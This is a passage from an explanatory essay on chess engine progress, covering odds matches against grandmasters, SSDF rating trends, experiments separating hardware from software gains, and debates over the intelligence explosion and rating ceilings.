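After 2006 there was little point in matches on equal terms. To make the games competitive, organizers removed some of the engine's pieces before play began, a handicap known as material odds.

In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo, which played without a knight, 5–1. Smerdon noted in *Knight Slays Dragon* that Komodo's single win was the first official victory by an engine over a grandmaster in a rapid game at those odds. Four years later, a version of Lc0 trained for such games, also playing without a knight, faced the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial rapid match. Lc0 won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

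Komodo had scored one sixth of the points, and Lc0 scored five sixths. By Elo's formula, Komodo performed 280 points below its opponent and Lc0 280 points above, a difference of 560 points if the two grandmasters were equally strong. The leader of the SSDF list in December 2023 was only 84 points above the leader in 2019. Most of the 560-point difference probably comes from training Lc0's network for odds games, a skill that would hardly show in games between engines on equal terms.

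The handicaps have since grown. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, lost 14–2 to an engine that started without a knight. They played blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. Nakamura also lost a later blitz match 9.5–4.5 when the engine started without a rook, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* by Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman describes a contest in which the engine gave up its queen in return for a knight. Of the titled players who tried, only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won a prize for a positive score, 20–14.

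More thinking time reduces the engine's advantage. In November 2025, 17 players in Jerusalem faced Lc0 at rook odds in classical games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 18 wins for the engine, 8 draws and 5 losses, a performance rating of 2321. In blitz against elite grandmasters, its performance rating with the same handicap was 2909. Kaufman estimates that at classical speed an evenly matched opponent at knight odds would have a FIDE rating of about 2600, although the Jerusalem event included only two games at those odds. Blass (2025), who organized the event, expected the engine to lose to the very best players with that handicap.

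These odds games bring the score back into the range where ratings can be estimated from it, but the resulting rating is for the engine and the handicap together. If Lc0 is rated 3586 on the human scale and a fair match at knight odds needs an opponent rated 2600, playing without the knight lowers Lc0's rating by 986 points. If Lc0 is rated only 3300, the reduction is 700 points. The odds games fit either figure equally well. Separating the engine's strength from the effect of the handicap would require an independent estimate of how many rating points a knight is worth at the same speed and level of play.

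## What the long-run trend has been used to argue

Several writers have used the rise of chess computers as evidence about AI progress in general. They have argued that progress is gradual, that machines can take decades to cross the range of human ability and still seem to overtake people suddenly, that software matters as well as hardware, and that human ability is not a natural limit on machines. Most of them used the SSDF's ratings or other records of computer chess rather than Our World in Data's chart.

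### Gradual progress

AI Impacts, a project that studies past technologies for clues about the future of AI, searched for sudden jumps in the SSDF's year-end ratings from 1984 to 2018, which it took from Wikipedia. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. No jump reached ten years, the project's threshold for a substantial break in a trend. One jump stood out in 2008, when the top rating rose from 2935 to 3238, equal to four years of progress by this measure.

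That figure can be checked against the leaders' average gain of 57 points a year from 1984 to 2007. At that rate, the 303-point rise would have taken a little over five years, but it took one, which put the ratings about four years ahead of the trend.

From 1984 to 2023 the top rating rose by 1955 points, or 50 a year, but the pace varied a lot.

| Period | SSDF year-end leader, start and end | Average gain per year |
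|---|---|---|
| 1984–2007 | 1631 to 2935 | 57 |
| 2007–2008 | 2935 to 3238 | 303 |
| 2008–2013 | 3238 to 3241 | less than 1 |
| 2013–2018 | 3241 to 3502 | 52 |
| 2018–2023 | 3502 to 3586 | 17 |

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) traced the 2008 jump to two simultaneous changes. The SSDF moved some programs to a PC with four times as many cores, twice the clock speed and a 64-bit operating system, and Deep Rybka 3 replaced an older Rybka as the top program. The average program gained 120 points then, which leaves about 180 points of the jump for the new Rybka. Two other rating lists, CCRL and the Chess Engine Grand Tournament (CEGT), also recorded large jumps around the same time, although neither had changed its hardware.

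hippke, a user of the forum LessWrong who has run several experiments on chess engines, called the jump an artifact of the SSDF's list and wrote that similar lists don't have it. Grace's comparison is better evidence because it names the lists and plots their records. But CEGT cut its top ratings by about 200 points in 2012, so the size of the software jump is less certain than its existence.

The flat stretch after 2008 partly offsets the jump. From 2007 to 2013, the leaders gained 51 points a year, almost exactly the long-run average. Progress was steady over decades but uneven from year to year. The SSDF's leaders had run on the same 1.2 GHz processor since 2001, and they ran on its replacement until 2016, so several years of hardware progress entered the ratings at once. Software also advanced unevenly. Grace found that the best engine of 2013 was 256 points stronger than a leading Rybka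 of 2006 on the same number of processors, and that nearly all of this gain had come in one jump.

The slowdown after 2018 was slightly smaller than the table suggests. On the December 2023 list, the top engine was rated 84 points above the engine that led in 2019. That is a gain of 21 points a year, still less than half the average.

Our World in Data's chart may contain a larger jump than any that AI Impacts measured. If the chart includes Deep Blue, its line rises by 300 to 400 points in 1996, depending on which level of the SSDF list the earlier values use. That rise would come from the switch from home computers to a supercomputer. Regan gives Deep Thought, Deep Blue's forerunner, a rating of 2552 around 1989, when the SSDF's leader was near 2000.

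Even a smooth chess curve is weak evidence about other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which includes the chess case, examined 38 trends and found jumps of at least ten years in 20 of them. The project looked for technologies that might have jumped, so the share among all technologies is probably lower. Chess may be biased in the opposite direction. A commenter on Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) argued that an unusually long history implies unusually slow progress. If one breakthrough had solved chess in 1970, there would be no forty-year curve to plot.

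### Crossing the human range

In a separate study, AI Impacts estimated that computers took about 49 years to go from beginner level to superhuman chess, from a machine rated about 800 in 1957 to Rybka 1.2 in 2006. The 1957 rating comes from a graph in Hans Moravec's book *Robot*, which doesn't appear to give a source for it. The other graph AI Impacts found, by L. Stephen Coles, shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, before any computer had run a complete chess program.

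The weak source matters less than it might seem. Alex Bernstein's 1957 program was the first complete one, so the crossing can't have begun much earlier. If 800 is too generous, the crossing began later. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), the program MacHack drew one game and lost four in its first tournament, ten years after Bernstein's program. MacHack was probably above beginner level if it could draw with a tournament player, so the crossing took roughly 40 to 50 years.

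Computers crossed the top of the range in much less time. The top-rated programs on the SSDF list passed 2500, the threshold for the grandmaster title, in 1999 and the human record seven years later. Andy Jones's essay *Horses* (December 2025) contrasts the steady gains of chess engines with the quick reversal in their results against grandmasters. The next table tests this claim by using Elo's formula to calculate the expected scores of two human players against the top SSDF programs.

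| Year | SSDF leader's rating | Expected score of a player rated 2800 | Expected score of a player rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2138 | 98% | 89% |
| 1995 | 2306 | 94% | 75% |
| 2000 | 2607 | 75% | 35% |
| 2005 | 2808 | 49% | 15% |
| 2010 | 3227 | 8% | 1.5% |

A player rated 2800 goes from a comfortable lead over the top computers to near-certain defeat in ten years. An ordinary grandmaster loses the lead earlier, in the late 1990s. Both reversals follow from the shape of Elo's curve, which is steepest when the players are equal. If computers gain a constant 50 points a year, a person's expected score against them falls from 75 to 25 percent in less than eight years, and from 90 to 10 percent in about 15. The change was faster in the 2000s because the top computers gained 62 points a year, partly due to the 2008 jump.

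These percentages are predictions, and games confirm only some of them. The drawn matches of 2002 and 2003 fit the table well, but nobody has tested the 8 percent for 2010 in a match on equal terms. If games between computers exaggerated differences in strength, the reversal was slower than the percentages suggest. If only half of the SSDF's gains after 2000 carried over to games against people, the player rated 2800 would still have expected to score 34 percent in 2010, a clear disadvantage but well short of a one-sided defeat.

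### Hardware and software

In 2003, Sonas attributed about 40 points a year of the growth in the SSDF's ratings to hardware upgrades and another 30 to software. He stressed that these figures applied only to games between computers. Like Tomic, he thought that extra search depth mattered less against people, who don't look nearly that far ahead. Programmers could also buy older programs and search their opening moves for weaknesses, which would help less against people.

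Sonas's split relies on the SSDF's history, in which programs and computers improved together. Running one program at different speeds separates their effects. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke slowed Stockfish 8, one of the strongest engines of its time, to the speeds of old computers. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but the software to do it doesn't exist yet. From more than 10,000 simulated matches, some against older engines for calibration, hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would reach Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486 PC from 1994.

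The following year, hippke repeated the experiment and published the details in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Stockfish 8 started at a rating of 3302 while searching 17.5 million positions per move. It then played a copy of itself that had half as much time, and hippke subtracted the resulting rating difference. Twelve halvings, each tested over at least 100 games, brought the rating down to 1903. The first four lowered the rating by 97 points in total and the last four by 899, so extra speed helps a slow computer much more than a fast one.

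This time hippke concluded that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a PC from 1997, about nine years before the engines of the day did. The post's numbers are also consistent with 1995. A Pentium 75 from that year, running at 6,200 positions a second, would search about 140,000 positions in the 22.5 seconds that the experiment allows per move, enough for a rating above 2950. The difference between the two dates is within the error of "a factor of a few" that hippke gives for matching speeds to years before 2000. With either date, the improvement in software was equivalent to about a decade of improvement in PC hardware.

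Christiano had asked for the reverse experiment, with an old engine on a new computer. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) matched Stockfish 3 from 2013 against Stockfish 13 from 2021. Affordable processors had become about eight times faster in those years, but Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13. An eightfold speedup gave it 189 points. That was half of the 379 points between the two versions on CCRL's list, but only 30 percent of the 631 points that Stockfish's developers had measured by playing versions against each other. Self-play evidently inflates differences, and the same bias probably exaggerated how much Stockfish 8 lost when slowed down. If so, Stockfish 8 would have done even better on old PCs. All the games between Stockfish 3 and 13 were very fast, so the split between hardware and software gains might differ at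 classical speeds.

In a longer comparison, software accounted for a larger share of the improvement. hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a modern processor. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which corresponds to a rating gap of 941 points. If Stockfish is rated 3630, Rebel's rating on the modern processor was 2689, compared with 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. About 200 times as much computing therefore raised Rebel's rating by 274 points, or 23 percent of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the modern processor.

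The 2415 rating comes from an SSDF list of December 1996, before the association lowered all its ratings by 100 points. Subtracting 100 points from the 2415 raises hardware's share to 28 percent, though the 3630 rating comes from a different list and may also need correcting. Still, hippke warned against quoting a single percentage. Each doubling of speed adds fewer points than the last, so hardware's share shrinks as the period gets longer.

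Christiano had also pointed out that two categories aren't enough, because some new software is better at any speed, while some is better only because it was designed for faster computers. He proposed two matches to separate these effects. One would slow the new engine until it was level with the old engine on its original hardware, and the other would speed up the old engine until it was level with the new one on modern hardware. The Rebel experiment resembles the second match, so its 77 percent for software includes both kinds of improvement. That figure also includes the effect of Stockfish 13's neural network, which took modern computers to train and so couldn't have been produced in 1996.

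Thompson and colleagues used the historical record and got a very different result. They collected data on programs from 1957 to 2019, using games against people up to 2006 and the World Computer Chess Championship after that. Ratings rose by 242 points with each tenfold increase in computing power, and computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in ratings. But later programs had both faster computers and better software, so comparing ratings with computing power alone attributes some of the software's gains to hardware. At 242 points per tenfold increase, a 200-fold speedup should add about 560 points, twice what Rebel gained. Rebel's design may explain some of the shortfall, but the experiments are better evidence of how much hardware contributed because they hold the program fixed.

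### Linear gains and the intelligence explosion

Computer scientist Ed Felten used the chess curve to question whether self-improving AI would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In January 2018, writing for Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, he presented a graph from the Electronic Frontier Foundation in which chess ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years. Computing power and the efficiency of algorithms had grown exponentially over the same period. If designing better machines is like chess, Felten argued, each increase in a machine's intelligence will speed up its design work by less than the previous one did. In his simple model, intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so over time T it grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

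Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses the results of Thompson and colleagues to make a similar argument. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, the number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent.

But whether the trend is a straight line depends on the rating scale. A gain of 50 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by 1.33, so gaining 50 points a year doubles them every 2.4 years. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted that an exponential version of Elo would make identical predictions. He defended the usual scale as the natural one because chess officials sort players into classes 200 points wide. When a reader replied that only the order of players is meaningful and that every numerical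 scale is arbitrary, Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess.

Grace suggests that a better test for self-improvement is to measure output in the same units as input. Stockfish 13 matched its 2013 predecessor with 1/32 of the computing, so the software's efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years. On that measure, chess software improved exponentially. But an explosion also depends on how much extra work each improvement took, and the chess ratings don't measure the programmers' time or the computing used for testing.

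### Is there a ceiling?

After passing the human record, the top-rated computers on the SSDF list gained another 684 points between 2006 and 2023. AI Impacts wrote in 2020 that it knew of no particular upper bound to chess performance. In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford compares Carlsen's rating of 2882 with engine ratings above 3600 and likens playing such an engine to playing God.

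Yet there probably is a bound, and Regan shows how to calculate it. Suppose an engine rated R can draw a share d of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one. It then scores at least d/2 per game, so by Elo's formula no opponent can be rated more than

x = 400 × log10((2 − d)/d)

points above R through games with that engine. If the engine can always draw half its games, the ceiling is at most 191 points higher. If it can draw only one game in ten, the limit is about 510 points. The assumption is stronger than it sounds, because a perfectly predictable engine might lose to the same trick every time. Regan notes that the engine may have to choose slightly worse moves at random to prevent this.

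Felten applied the argument in 2018, using Regan's research to put perfect play at about 3600, and expected ratings to level off within a few years. Growth in the top rating on the SSDF list then slowed to 17 points a year, and the top rating was 3586 at the end of 2023. That fits the forecast, but slower growth doesn't prove that engines were close to perfect, because draws can hide differences in strength. Stockfish 16 and Stockfish 18 were still 64 points apart in Pohl's 2026 ratings, which use games from unbalanced openings.

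Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, put the ceiling for engine ratings at about 4000. He argued that chess is a draw with correct play, and that a strong enough engine will always find the draw. Most experts believe that correct play leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. Friedel offered no calculation for the 4000 figure. One of his readers had estimated a ceiling of 3800 in about 2010, based on how the share of draws grew as engines got stronger and had more time. That reader now thought 3700 might be closer.

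These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing which rating list they refer to. Pohl's rating for Stockfish 16 is 229 points higher than the SSDF's, which is more than the gap between 3800 and 4000. A correspondence chess master who commented on Felten's post proposed a test that avoids ratings. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, so testers could have engines play these positions without access to the solutions and count their mistakes.

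The trend is relevant to other abilities because it shows that the best human chess players were far from the limit, even after centuries of study. The chart could show this because Elo ratings are open-ended and can keep rising as long as new engines beat old ones. Scores on a test marked by percentage correct have to flatten near 100, even if ability is still growing.

It is much less clear how far that result extends. Chess has exact rules and an undisputed result after every game, so engines can play millions of games against themselves and learn from each one. Regan expects the ceiling to be higher in Go, where games are longer and a tiny difference can decide the winner. Managing a company or treating a patient has no exact rules that determine success, and feedback may take years. The chess record shows that human performance need not be the limit of a task, but not how far above it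 the limit lies in work like this, or how quickly a machine could approach that limit.
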